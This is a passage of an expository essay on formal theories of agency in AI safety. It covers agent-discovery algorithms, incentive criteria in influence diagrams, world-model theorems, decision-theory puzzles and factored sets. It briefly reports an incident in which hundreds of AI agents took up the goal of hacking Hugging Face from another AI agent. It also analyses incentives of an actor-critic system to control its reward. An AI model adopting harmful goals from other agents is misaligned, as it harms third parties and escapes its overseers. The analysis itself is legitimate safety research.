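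Kenton and colleagues prove three theorems about these algorithms:

- Applying Algorithms 1 and 2 to a causal game that satisfies the assumptions below recovers its diagram exactly.
- Under the same assumptions, applying Algorithm 3 to a diagram and then Algorithm 2 to the result gives back the original diagram.
- Applying Algorithm 2 to a mechanised graph and then Algorithm 3 gives back the original graph, if it came from such a game and every mechanism with an incoming arrow has at least one that is terminal. This extra condition is necessary because a mechanised graph can contain arrows that a diagram can't record.

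The assumptions are:

1. Paths from decisions to utilities connect all the decisions and utilities of each agent, and never connect those of different agents.
2. Agents know about every change to a mechanism and respond optimally in every situation.
3. Agents always break ties in the same way. Otherwise the mouse might switch sides for no reason in the last two rows of the table, which would create a false arrow.
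4. Only decisions have mechanisms with incoming terminal arrows.
5. The experimenter can make each variable any deterministic function of its parents.

The fourth assumption deserves more scrutiny than it gets. The proof uses it directly to show that the algorithm never marks a non-decision variable as a decision. The theorem therefore assumes, rather than proves, that only agents adapt because of their effects. Under weaker assumptions, Algorithm 2 can still find every decision, but it may also mark variables that are not decisions.

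Kenton and colleagues single out the first assumption as the one that excludes interesting cases. If a robot helps a human and both have the same utility, the algorithm treats them as one agent. The algorithm can also miss an agent. Suppose a teacher sets an exam and cares only about what a student learns, while the student cares about marks. The exam affects only the marks, because the student has studied before it takes place. But the teacher's *policy* for setting exams affects what the student studies. Algorithm 1 holds the student's policy fixed when it tests the teacher's, so the teacher has no reason to adapt in that test, and Algorithm 2 marks the exam as a chance node.

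### A diagram with a missing agent

The procedure can also correct a plausible diagram. In an actor-critic reinforcement learning system, the critic estimates the reward each action would bring, and the actor chooses the action with the highest estimate. The action affects the state of the environment, which determines the reward. The critic's utility is highest when its estimate for the chosen action equals the reward.

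A modeller who treated the critic as the only agent and the action as a chance node would wrongly conclude from Everitt and colleagues' criterion that the system has no instrumental control incentive on the state or the reward. The criterion gives this result because no directed path in the diagram runs from the critic's estimates through the state or the reward to the critic's utility. Yet the whole system learns to get more reward by influencing the state. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano raised this case in 2019 as a reason to doubt incentive analysis.

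Experiments on the mechanisms reveal the mistake. If we change how the state responds to actions, the critic revises its estimates. The actor then changes its choices too, but only because the estimates have changed, since its choices stay the same if we hold the critic's policy fixed. If we reverse the actor's scoring, so that the action with the lowest estimate scores best, the actor switches to that action. The action is therefore a decision, and its utility is the critic's estimate for it.

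The corrected diagram has two agents, so the single-agent criterion no longer applies. Kenton and colleagues say that an incentive concept for several agents would have to capture the actor and critic's combined influence. However, if we leave out the critic's variables, the remaining action, state and reward form an accurate diagram with one agent, and that agent does have an incentive to control the state and the reward.

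Kenton and colleagues also found a problem with Everitt and colleagues' diagram of a recommender that earns reward for predicted clicks. This remedy works only if the click model hasn't learned from people whom the system has already influenced. The diagram is the same whether or not it has, but in the mechanised graph, training on such people adds an arrow from the way posts change opinions to the way the system computes predicted clicks. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the incentive criteria are reliable only if the mechanisms of non-decision variables do not respond to other mechanisms. Everitt is an author of both papers, so he is conceding a substantial limitation of his own earlier work.

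### What the experimenter must supply

The marks depend on which variables the modeller lists. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct. If the graph has all three variables, the blueprint is a decision and the correctness of the reading is a utility, because the designer would have drawn a different blueprint for a different temperature scale. The thermometer becomes the decision if we leave out the blueprint, or the utility if we leave out the correctness of the reading. Kenton and colleagues accept this and say that the marks are relative to a frame. All three descriptions are reasonable, but the experiments can't find an agent that the modeller's variables leave out.

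We also have to know which variables are ordinary and which are mechanisms. Ryan Carey, a co-author of *Agent Incentives*, raised this objection in a comment on zac_kenton's 2022 forum post *Discovering Agents*, which summarizes the paper. He asked whether a spinal reflex counts as a policy, and whether an ant that decides to fight is acting on a desire to save its queen. He doubted that such questions have right answers, and thought the definition showed how hard it is to identify agents more than how to identify them.

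In reply, Tom Everitt pointed to an appendix in which the division between mechanisms and ordinary variables comes from repetition. Suppose a gambler repeatedly chooses a slot machine and sees what it pays. Her policy in the second round depends on her choice and the payout in the first. If we remove the first round's choice and payout from the graph, an arrow remains from the payout mechanism to her second-round policy. Merging the mechanisms of the two rounds then gives the usual mechanised graph. On this account, a change to a mechanism lasts through many rounds, while a change to an ordinary variable affects only one.

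That works for the gambler and the mouse, but less well for agents that learn quickly. A comment on the same *Discovering Agents* post objects that people can change their policy in response to a single event, and that others can anticipate this. The graph would then need arrows from ordinary variables to mechanisms, but Algorithm 1 returns an error if it finds such an arrow.

Running time is a further obstacle. On the forum, zac_kenton estimated that it grows with the square of the number of variables. The number of pairs does grow that way, but the algorithm as written may have to try every setting of all the other variables for each pair. With 20 two-valued variables, there are 380 ordered pairs and 262,144 settings for each, or about 100 million comparisons before we include the mechanisms. The paper mentions that faster methods exist under extra assumptions. zac_kenton also suggested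 merging variables, which should still let us tell whether there are any agents, but not how many.

Everitt replied to such worries in the *Discovering Agents* discussion that the method's main value is conceptual. He wrote that nobody can yet run an algorithm that lists all the agents in an environment, but that knowing what experiment would settle a question helps people think about it. The actor-critic case supports this view, since one can correct that diagram by thinking through the experiments without running any.

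### Does retraining count as adapting?

If somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still switch it on when the room gets cold. The thermostat doesn't adapt, so it is not an agent by this definition. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues say that in most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the policy it produces isn't, because the policy stays fixed after training.

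This seems awkward for a theory meant to help with safety, since people usually worry about the trained system. Their reply is that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that made them, so we should include that process when we look for goals. In the forum discussion, Everitt said that a spinal reflex likewise inherits its agency from evolution, because humans would have evolved a different reflex in a different world. He hoped to develop a notion of "proper agents", which can adapt without further evolution, design or training. He counted humans as proper agents, but probably not ants.

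Language models make it harder to say what counts as adapting. Suppose we tell a model that a command which used to save files now deletes them, and it stops using the command, though its weights haven't changed. If we treat our message as informing the model of a change in a mechanism, the model has adapted its policy. If we treat the message as an observation, the policy is a fixed rule from messages to actions, and that rule hasn't changed. The definition gives different answers depending on how we divide the variables, which was Carey's objection.

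An agent can also look like the rock if the experiments are too limited. The commuter ignores an unreliable forecast, so her policy would never change if we could vary only the forecast's accuracy, and only between 50% and 60%. Finding adaptation is therefore good evidence for an agent, but failing to find it is much weaker evidence against one.

### Must a capable agent contain a model of the world?

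A system that adapts well to many changes presumably knows something about how the world works. Richens and Everitt (2024) prove a version of this in *Robust agents learn causal world models* for systems whose *regret*, the shortfall from the best achievable result, stays below some limit after each of a large set of interventions on the environment. We can work out an approximate causal model of the environment from such a system's policies after these interventions, and the model is exact if the policies are optimal. The converse was already known, since anyone with a causal model can use it to find good policies after an intervention.

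The umbrella example shows how decisions can reveal probabilities. Suppose we know the commuter's utilities but not how often she thinks it rains. She sees nothing about the day's weather before she leaves, and takes the umbrella if she thinks the chance of rain is above 20%. We tell her that we will prevent any rain on a randomly chosen share m of days, and gradually increase m. If she originally thought the chance was 30%, it falls to 0.3 × (1 − m), so she stops taking the umbrella when m passes one third. We can then calculate her original estimate as 0.2 / (1 − 1/3) = 0.3. Richens and Everitt also recovered causal relationships from an agent's policies in a test on synthetic data.

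We can use the theorem to infer that a system contains a causal model only if the system can adapt when we inform it of a change. If we instead retrain it from scratch in each changed environment, the resulting policies together contain a causal model, but the information may have come from the environments, and each policy may contain little of it.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem in *General agents contain world models* by considering a single fixed policy that takes a goal as part of its input. Each goal is either a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, and the agent can fully observe the state and get from any state to any other. The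 agent has at least two actions and doesn't randomize.

For n above 1, one can then use the policy to estimate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose an agent on the mouse's ice goes right 100 times, starting from the middle each time. It must first bet on whether it will slip at most k times or more than k times. With a 25% chance of slipping, an optimal agent bets on "more than k" up to k = 24 and on "at most k" from k = 25. The value of k at which it switches shows how slippery the ice is. A less reliable agent may choose wrongly when the odds are nearly even, which makes the estimate less precise.

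For P = 0.75, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.065. An agent with only a tenth of the best possible success rate (δ = 0.9) must know the probability about as accurately if it can handle goals with 1,001 steps, because the error is then at most about 0.061. For a rare event with P = 0.001, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error can be nearly five times P, so the agent needn't know whether the event is possible.

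The bound gives no information for n = 1, and a second theorem shows that a better proof couldn't change this. An agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without a world model, because it only needs to know which action is more likely to succeed. For example, the mouse's choices reveal whether p is above one half, but not whether it is 0.75 or 0.95. So the mouse counts as an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition without having to know much about the ice. Conversely, a fixed policy that can achieve many long goals must contain an accurate model, but may not count as an agent, because it wouldn't adapt if the environment changed.

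The agents in the two results also need different kinds of knowledge. In posts about the 2025 paper, Everitt (2025) said that an agent needs less causal knowledge to generalize across tasks than to cope with changes in its environment. Transition probabilities describe what follows each action, but not which parts of a state cause which others.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the 2025 theorem to agents that can't observe everything, agents that randomize, and less general agents. The model one can recover from a randomizing agent is less accurate.

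In these theorems, Richens and his co-authors use "world model" to mean only that the policy determines approximate transition probabilities. They don't show that the agent stores these probabilities anywhere in particular or consults them when it acts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people also use the term for video generators, learned simulators and several other things.

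### How goal-directed is it?

Algorithm 2 gives a yes-or-no answer, but adaptation comes in degrees. *Agency from a causal perspective* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2023) proposes measuring how quickly a system adapts, how well it does so, and to which changes. For example, a person who feels cold can quickly put on a coat, while a species may take many generations to evolve thicker fur. The paper also lists other dimensions of agency, such as how many options a system has, how much its actions influence, and whether its decisions all serve the same goal. A system can rank high on one dimension and low on another. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, pursues its goal more coherently than a human does but has far fewer options.

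*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) measures how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal given in its instructions. The tests use a simulated world of blocks, where one task is to build a tower. The researchers compare the model's result with the best result that its relevant abilities, such as measuring blocks, would allow. A score of 1 means the model makes full use of these abilities, and 0 means it does no better than chance. For example, if random stacking produced towers of 20 cm on average, and the model averaged 80 cm when its abilities would allow 100 cm, it would score (80 − 20) / (100 − 20) = 0.75.

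A model that measures badly can still score 1 if it makes full use of the ability it has, so the score distinguishes lack of ability from lack of effort. This depends on testing the model's abilities accurately, and a score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated them. The method also takes the goal as given, whereas Kenton and colleagues want to discover it.

*Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, treats precise definitions of an AI system's goals and beliefs as an open problem. It cites an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking the website Hugging Face. They got that goal from another AI agent, not from a human. One available measure is a system's *time horizon*, the difficulty of the hardest tasks at which it succeeds about half the time. This tracks what the system can accomplish on its own, but not what it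 is trying to do.

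## How would a factored set represent an agent that observes and decides?

A factored set can represent an agent as a variable whose values are the policies it could adopt. Influence diagrams use an information link to show what an agent observes. A factored set has no links, so Garrabrant defines observation through histories. Under his definition, an agent observes a fact if it can plan for each case as though no other case could occur. This agrees with the information link for an ordinary decision, but differs from it when somebody predicts the agent's policy and acts on the prediction.

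### Two conditions

Let A be the agent's choice, E an event, and W everything the agent cares about. A observes E with respect to W if:

1. A is orthogonal to whether E holds.
2. A is orthogonal to W given that E does not hold.

The first condition means the agent can't affect whether E is true. The second means that if E is false, the agent's choice makes no difference to anything it cares about. The agent can then safely assume that E is true, even if it isn't. For example, a fire warden's evacuation plan doesn't affect whether a fire starts, and the plan doesn't matter if there is never a fire. The warden can therefore write it as if the building were on fire.

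To observe a variable X, the agent needs a separate plan for each value of X. Formally, A must be orthogonal to X and be the common refinement of variables, one for each value of X. The variable for a given value must be orthogonal to W given that X does not have that value. Garrabrant describes this as dividing the agent into subagents that each observe a different value.

These definitions are precise, but they come from the last part of Garrabrant's paper, which he calls much more speculative than the rest. He thinks some of the ideas there will very likely be dead ends. The fundamental theorem applies to both conditions, so each is equivalent to a statistical independence that holds whenever the factors are independent. But Garrabrant proves no theorem about observation and gives no worked example of it in the paper.

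### The umbrella as a factored set

The following calculation is therefore not Garrabrant's. It uses the commuter who can see whether it is raining before she decides whether to carry an umbrella. There are three factors with two values each: the weather (R), what she does if it is rainy (A_rain) and what she does if it is dry (A_dry). Her policy A is the common refinement of the last two, so it has four values. Let W be the weather together with whether she actually carries the umbrella, which is enough to determine her utility. The histories are:

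| | Without conditioning | Given rain | Given dry weather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | {R} | Empty | Empty |
| Plan for rain | {A_rain} | {A_rain} | {A_rain} |
| Plan for dry weather | {A_dry} | {A_dry} | {A_dry} |
| W | {R, A_rain, A_dry} | {A_rain} | {A_dry} |

The history of her policy is {A_rain, A_dry}, which doesn't overlap with the history of the weather, so the first condition holds. The second condition also holds, because her plan for rain shares no factor with W in dry weather, and her plan for dry weather shares no factor with W in rain. She therefore observes the weather.

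If she can't see the weather, the only factors are R and a single choice, to carry the umbrella or not. A variable with two values can't be divided into two smaller ones, so one of her two plans would have to be the whole choice. But her choice affects W whether or not it rains, so the second condition fails.

R, A_rain and A_dry are also the factors that Garrabrant and colleagues' construction produces from the graph rain → umbrella, because it creates one factor for each node and each setting of the node's parents. The information link and the definition of observation therefore agree here. They also agree for any decision node in any causal graph. The factors for a decision are never in the histories of its parents, because the graph has no cycles, and the factor for one setting of the parents affects nothing when the parents have another setting.

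The definition also distinguishes observing the weather from observing evidence about it. If the commuter sees only an unreliable forecast, she observes the forecast but not the rain. Either forecast is possible on a dry day, so both of her plans can matter then, and neither is a plan for rain alone. An agent can also observe something without using it. A commuter who always carries her umbrella still observes the weather if she could have planned differently for rain and for dry weather.

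The agreement depends on keeping A_rain and A_dry as separate factors. Merging a node's factors, as in the rearrest example, doesn't change which nodes are orthogonal. But if we merge A_rain and A_dry, the merged factor is in the history of both plans and in the history of W whatever the weather. The commuter then no longer counts as observing the weather, although she sees it as clearly as before. Garrabrant's definition requires the model to treat her two plans as separate choices, while an information link doesn't. This matters because real plans may well be correlated, for instance if cautious people carry umbrellas in all weather.

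Garrabrant's earlier theory of Cartesian frames starts from an agent's options. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021) defines a frame as a set of acts, a set of environment states, and a function that gives the resulting world for each act and state. We can picture it as a table with acts as rows and states as columns. In forum posts on this theory, Garrabrant defined observables as the sets of worlds for which the agent can implement all conditional policies. The commuter who sees the weather has four rows, including "carry it if it rains, otherwise leave it", while the commuter who can't see it has only "carry" and "leave". A factored set with two factors and a map to worlds is in effect a Cartesian frame, except that it doesn't record which factor is the agent. Garrabrant thinks factored sets keep many benefits of the older theory and add a meaningful notion of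 time, which Cartesian frames mostly lack.

### Seeing without observing

Garrabrant names two thought experiments in which an agent sees something but does not observe it in his sense. The first is transparent Newcomb, a variant of Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes both versions. In the original, an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one that contains $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time put $1 million in the closed box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. In transparent Newcomb, the agent can see into both boxes before choosing, and the predictor put the million in the closed box if and only if it expected the agent to take only that box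 on seeing it full.

We can model the transparent version with three factors, which are what the agent does if the box is full (A_full), what it does if the box is empty (A_empty), and whether the predictor makes a mistake. A_full and the predictor's mistake factor determine whether the box is full. The first condition fails because the agent's policy and the contents of the box share the factor A_full. The second condition holds because the plan for a full box doesn't affect what the agent gets if the box is empty, and vice versa.

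The second thought experiment is counterfactual mugging, which Vladimir Nesov described in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. The agent sees that the coin has landed tails. Its choice can't affect the coin, so the first condition holds. But its plan for tails determines whether it receives $10,000 after heads, so the second condition fails.

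The formula for expected utility shows why both conditions matter. With a 30% chance of rain, the commuter's expected utility is

0.3 · u(rain, a_rain) + 0.7 · u(dry, a_dry)

Each plan appears in only one term and the weights are fixed, so she can find the best policy by choosing the best action for each kind of weather separately, as people normally do when they see that it's raining.

In transparent Newcomb, what the agent plans to do if it sees a full box changes the probability that the second box is full. An agent who sees the million gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes. But an agent whose policy is to take both usually finds the second box empty, and its expected winnings are 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. An agent who takes only the second box when it is full, and both boxes when it is empty, can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010.

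In counterfactual mugging, heads and tails each have a fixed probability of one half, but the agent's plan for tails affects the payoff in both cases. Once the coin has landed tails, paying the $100 looks like a pure loss, but the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 if the predictor is never wrong.

| | Choice can't affect the fact | Each plan matters only in its own case |
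|---|---|---|
| Umbrella, weather visible | Yes | Yes |
| Umbrella, weather hidden | Yes | No |
| Transparent Newcomb | No | Yes |
| Counterfactual mugging | Yes | No |

An information link represents the first row and the last two in the same way, because in all three the agent knows the relevant fact when it chooses. If we draw the link and translate the graph into a factored set, both conditions hold automatically. The translated model is wrong about the two puzzles because the graph omits the predictor's access to the agent's policy.

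Garrabrant also suggests that an agent might adopt orthogonality as a simplifying assumption. Someone looking at a coin that landed heads may assume that her decision has no effect on worlds where it landed tails. The assumption may be only approximately true, but an agent that is part of the world it reasons about has to work with approximations. In counterfactual mugging, the corresponding assumption costs the agent $4,950 on average.

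### Where the predictor goes in a mechanised graph

MacDermott and colleagues show the predictor's access explicitly, using mechanism nodes, which stand for the rules behind ordinary variables. In their graph of Newcomb's problem, arrows run from the agent's decision rule to the decision and to the mechanism of the prediction. The transparent version adds an arrow from the prediction to the decision, because the agent sees the result of the prediction.

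This graph has no cycle because the predictor responds to the rule, not to the decision itself. In some less carefully specified versions of transparent Newcomb, the predictor fills the box if and only if it expects the agent to take one box. An agent who takes one box only when the million is missing then makes every prediction false. A graph of this version would have a cycle, because the decision and the prediction would influence each other. A factored set can't represent it with a perfect predictor either, since every combination of factor values must give an outcome, and this policy leads to no consistent outcome.

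The graph lets MacDermott and colleagues express rival theories of rational choice as different calculations on the same model. *Evidential decision theory* recommends the act that would be the best news, while *causal decision theory* recommends the act with the best effects. *Functional decision theory* recommends choosing as if one were setting the output of every copy of one's decision procedure. If U is utility and D is the decision, the three theories maximize:

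- Evidential: E[U | D = d, observations]
- Causal: E[U | do(D = d), observations]
- Functional: E[U | do(rule = r)]

In the original Newcomb problem, the decision is evidence about the rule, and so about the prediction. An evidential decision theorist expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both, so takes one. Pearl's intervention on the decision cuts the arrow from the rule to the decision, so a causal decision theorist treats the contents of the closed box as fixed and takes both boxes to gain $1,000. Intervening on the rule changes both the decision and the prediction, so a functional decision theorist takes one box.

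In the transparent version, the contents are already known, so the decision provides no further evidence about them. The evidential theorist now agrees with the causal one and takes both boxes. The functional theorist still takes one, because the calculation ignores what the agent has seen. MacDermott and colleagues call this property *updatelessness*. It requires two changes, choosing a rule instead of an act and no longer conditioning on observations. They combine it with the three notions of dependence to get six theories:

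| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Causal | Both boxes | Both boxes | Defect |
| Updateful functional | One box | Both boxes | Cooperate |
| Updateless evidential | One box | One box | Cooperate |
| Updateless causal | One box | One box | Defect |
| Functional | One box | One box | Cooperate |

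(One sentence of the paper has causal decision theorists take one box in transparent Newcomb, but this is a slip, since its argument and its own table say the opposite.)

The paper doesn't discuss counterfactual mugging, but its formulas also apply there. An agent that conditions on tails refuses to pay because it compares losing $100 with losing nothing, while an updateless agent pays because it compares an expected gain of $4,950 with nothing. Updating on the weather, by contrast, doesn't change what the commuter does. Garrabrant's conditions thus help explain why people can usually update on what they see without losing anything.

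In the last column of the table, the agent faces an opponent with the same source code. Each would like to defect, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. If intervening on the agent's rule means physically altering one program, the opponent is unaffected, and a causal theorist defects even when choosing a rule. Functional decision theory instead uses a "logical" intervention, which changes what the source code does wherever it runs. MacDermott and colleagues say nobody knows how to learn the effects of such interventions, even in principle. We can learn what evidential decision theory needs by watching similar agents, and what causal decision theory needs by assigning acts to them at random, as long as the predictor can't foresee the assignment.

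As with the two calculators, the two programs' policies are a single variable in a factored set that ignores malfunctions, which is what functional decision theory requires. But the modeller builds this in by choosing the outcomes, so it doesn't explain how an agent could discover which processes in the world are running its program.

The two formalisms also divide a policy differently. A mechanised graph has a single node for the whole decision rule. In transparent Newcomb, the arrow from that node to the prediction doesn't show that only the plan for a full box matters to the predictor. A factored set can show this, and the plan for an empty box counts as observing that the box is empty under Garrabrant's definition. To get this result from a graph, we would have to split the rule into one node for each observation. If we kept the rule as one node, it would translate into one factor, and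 even the commuter would not observe the weather.

### Undoing causal loops

An agent chooses an action because of its likely effects, so the effects can seem to come both before and after the decision. In the chess example from Filan's interview, my guess about your next move influences my move, which influences your next move. Garrabrant thinks such loops arise because we are tempted to treat an agent's model of the effects and the effects as one thing, since they are so closely related.

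He proposes treating the model as a coarser version of the effects. Suppose I foresee only whether your reply will attack my queen. Your exact reply determines whether the queen is attacked, so my forecast is a function of your reply. In a factored set, a function of a variable always comes before that variable. The forecast can therefore come before my move, and my move before your reply, without any cycle. An ordinary causal graph would normally have an arrow from the exact reply to whether it attacks the queen, which is the wrong direction for this purpose.

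This works only if the forecast is always right. If I sometimes guess wrong, your reply doesn't determine my guess, so the guess is not a coarser version of the reply. In that case no new theory is needed, because guess → my move → your reply is already an ordinary graph without a cycle. Part of the order is also automatic, since whether your reply attacks my queen counts as before the reply even if I never thought about it. The substantive claim is that my decision comes between the guess and the reply, and we have to establish that from the histories of all three variables.

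Garrabrant says only that factored sets "possibly" make this proposal available, and he proves nothing about it. The same is true of a related idea, *conditional time*, in which X is before Y given an event if the history of X given that event is strictly contained in the history of Y given it. Suppose Alice speaks first if a coin lands heads, and Bob speaks first if it lands tails. The first speaker picks a bit at random, and the second repeats it but sometimes gets it wrong. The factors can be the coin and one source of randomness for each person. Without conditioning, both people's bits depend on all three factors, so each is before the other, but not strictly. Given heads, Alice's bit is strictly before Bob's, and given tails the order is reversed. We would need a separate influence diagram for each result of the coin. Garrabrant thinks conditional time could help to flatten some causal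 loops, but he isn't sure that it has any important philosophical meaning.

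## Which results could pass from one formalism to another?

Results about independence pass most easily from causal graphs to factored sets, because two nodes that a graph d-separates are also orthogonal in the corresponding factored set. Results about interventions pass only if the factored set includes outcomes in which someone overrides a mechanism. In the other direction, factored sets could help researchers choose the variables for an influence diagram or an experiment on agents, but the theory doesn't yet include an algorithm for choosing them.

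### What each proof uses

Everitt and colleagues proved their tests for incentives using several tools, not all of which work in factored sets. The table sorts the main results about influence diagrams by what their proofs need. The answers in the last column come from the arguments below, not from the papers.

| Result | What the proof uses | Does it hold in factored sets? |
|---|---|---|
| An observation is useless if it is independent of utility given the decision and the other observations | Independence | Yes, for any partition |
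| Which probabilities an optimal policy may depend on | Independence | Yes, for the factors |
| An agent can ignore all its nonrequisite observations at once | The intersection rule | No |
| If the diagram doesn't rule out value of information, some model has it | A model built along the paths of the graph | Only with a new proof |
| Tests for response incentives, value of control and instrumental control incentives | Interventions | Only in part |
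| Algorithms that discover agents | Experiments that break causal links | Only if the set includes the broken links |

Independence alone is enough to prove that some observations are useless. If an agent's utility is independent of X given its decision and its other observations, each decision has the same expected utility whatever X is, so the agent loses nothing by ignoring X. Everitt and colleagues note that this part of their theory doesn't require causal arrows. The argument works for any partition X of a factored set, since orthogonality guarantees the independence. The argument assumes that the agent's policy matters only through the decision it leads to. This assumption is false in transparent Newcomb, where a predictor reacts to the policy, but Garrabrant's two conditions for observation exclude such cases.

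We can also use independence to find which probabilities an agent needs to know. Geiger, Verma and Pearl (1989), in *d-Separation*, give each node an extra parent that represents its conditional probabilities. If the evidence d-separates this extra parent from the variable we want to predict, the node's probabilities can't affect the prediction. Kenton and colleagues use the same construction to work out which mechanisms a policy should respond to.

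Factored sets don't need the extra parents. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a variable's history given an event contains exactly the factors whose probabilities can affect the variable's distribution once we know the event. For the commuter with the umbrella, this result agrees with Kenton and colleagues' algorithm. If she can see the weather, her utility given the weather and her choice has an empty history, so the chance of rain doesn't matter. If she can't, her utility given that she leaves the umbrella at home has the weather in its history, so the chance of rain may matter.

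### Responding and controlling

The other incentives are different because their definitions involve interventions. In the umbrella example, an arrow runs from rain to the forecast. Reversing the arrow would allow the same probabilities, but preventing rain would then leave the forecast unchanged, so the commuter would no longer respond to rain.

A factored set lets us change factors, so we can still define a response incentive on a factor. With the policy fixed, an agent responds to a factor if the history of its decision contains that factor. If the factors include the weather and whether the forecast is wrong, a commuter who follows the forecast responds to both. We can extend this definition to another variable only when it doesn't matter how that variable gets its new value.

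Instrumental control incentives are harder to define. We have to ask how well the commuter would do if she carried her umbrella but got as wet as she would have without it. A factored set whose only factors are the weather and her choice has no such outcome. Translating the graph gives a larger set that does, because it has a separate factor for whether she gets wet in each combination of weather and choice.

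The graphical test for these incentives is easier to translate than the concept. A directed path runs from the decision through X to the utility exactly when, in the translated graph, the decision is strictly before X and X is strictly before the utility. This equivalence holds only for the graph's nodes. Suppose the umbrella drips on the hall floor on rainy days and the commuter doesn't care about the floor. In the smaller set, getting wet and having a wet floor have the same history, which consists of the weather and her choice. Both come after her choice and before her utility (though not strictly before it), so their order in time can't show that she has a reason to control whether she gets wet but not whether the floor does.

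### A photograph and one of its features

The two approaches give different answers about value of information in the following example, which is not from any of these papers. A sorting machine photographs an apple. The photograph X has two pixels, each independently red or green with equal probability. A program computes a feature Y, which is "ripe" if both pixels are red and "unripe" otherwise. The machine sees X and chooses a bin, and its utility is 1 if the bin matches Y and 0 otherwise. Would it gain anything by also seeing Y?

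The machine wouldn't benefit from seeing Y, because it can work out Y from the photograph. But under Everitt and colleagues' criterion, Y can have value of information. The diagram is X → Y → utility ← bin, with an information link from X to the bin. The arrow from Y to the utility is a path that stays open when we know X and the bin. The criterion has to allow for every model with this diagram, including those in which Y is noisy. If a human inspector replaced the program and departed from the rule at random in 10% of cases, the machine would choose the right bin 90% of the time from the photograph alone, and every time if it could see the inspector's verdict.

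In a factored set, the factors can be the two pixels and the machine's plan for each of the four photographs. Given any photograph and bin, Y has only one possible value, so its history is empty and it is orthogonal to the utility. Seeing Y therefore has no value, whatever the probabilities. To model the inspector, we would have to add a factor for his departures from the rule. That factor would be in the histories of both Y and the utility, so they would no longer be orthogonal.

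We don't need factored sets to get this answer, however. Ross Shachter's *Bayes-Ball* gives it too, provided the modeller marks Y as deterministic. To find out what is relevant to the utility, we imagine a ball that starts there and bounces around the diagram:

- From a child, the ball stops at an observed node. At an unobserved node it goes on to all the parents and, if the node is noisy, to all the children as well.
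- From a parent, the ball bounces back to all the parents of an observed node, and goes on to all the children of an unobserved one.

An unobserved node is relevant only if the ball leaves it towards its children. In the test case, the ball goes from the utility to the bin, where it stops, and also to Y. If Y is noisy, the ball goes on to Y's parents and children, so Y is relevant. If Y is deterministic, the ball goes only to the photograph and stops there because the machine has already seen the photograph, so Y is irrelevant.

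The same paper also has a procedure that lists the observations a decision might need. If the machine sees both the photograph and Y, this procedure lists Y and leaves out the photograph, because the ball reaches Y first, whether or not Y is deterministic, and stops there. The list is correct in that Y alone is enough to choose the right bin, but a careless user could wrongly take it to show that Y adds something to the photograph.

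### Useless separately but not together

A machine that sees both the photograph and Y can ignore either one without losing accuracy. If it ignores both, the best it can do is always choose the unripe bin, which is right for only 75% of apples.

This is a problem for translating Everitt and colleagues' proofs, which rely on the intersection rule to delete several links at once. If we replaced d-separation with orthogonality and kept the rest of the method, we would delete both links and lose the information.

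We can avoid this by deleting one link at a time and rechecking the remaining links after each deletion, as van Merwijk et al. do for problems with several decisions. The order of deletion then determines whether we keep the photograph or Y. This affects response incentives, which exist only if every optimal policy responds. A machine that looks only at the photograph doesn't react if someone tampers with Y, so there is no response incentive on Y. There is one on the photograph, because changing it also changes Y, and so affects even a machine that looks only at Y. A version of the test for factored sets would have to consider every way of deleting the links and permit an incentive only if a path survives in all of them.

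### Working backwards

Factored sets can identify irrelevant information that *Bayes-Ball* misses when an agent has to infer one of a function's inputs from its output, as in the earlier example of the clerk who copies the sent bit. Suppose an agent sees the bit received on the telegraph line (Y) and whether the line flipped it (V), and gets a utility of 1 for guessing the bit sent (X). Seeing X directly wouldn't help it guess, and orthogonality shows this. *Bayes-Ball* counts X as relevant because, like D-separation, it can't detect that Y and V determine X.

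If we change the function from XOR to AND, so that V indicates whether the line is working, seeing X does have value. The line works 80% of the time, and the sender transmits a 1 30% of the time. When the line is down, the agent guesses 0 and is wrong 30% of the time. Seeing X would therefore raise its expected utility by 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

The diagram and its marks don't distinguish the two cases. At the end of *Bayes-Ball*, Shachter suggests addressing this kind of limit by extending the model to represent which deterministic relationships are invertible.

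### Is there a criterion for arbitrary partitions?

These examples suggest a general criterion for value of information in factored sets. Let O be what the agent already sees, D its decision, W the outcome it cares about, and Y another variable that the agent can't influence. The proposed criterion is that seeing Y can have value if and only if Y and W are not orthogonal given O and D. Neither Y nor O has to be a node in a graph.

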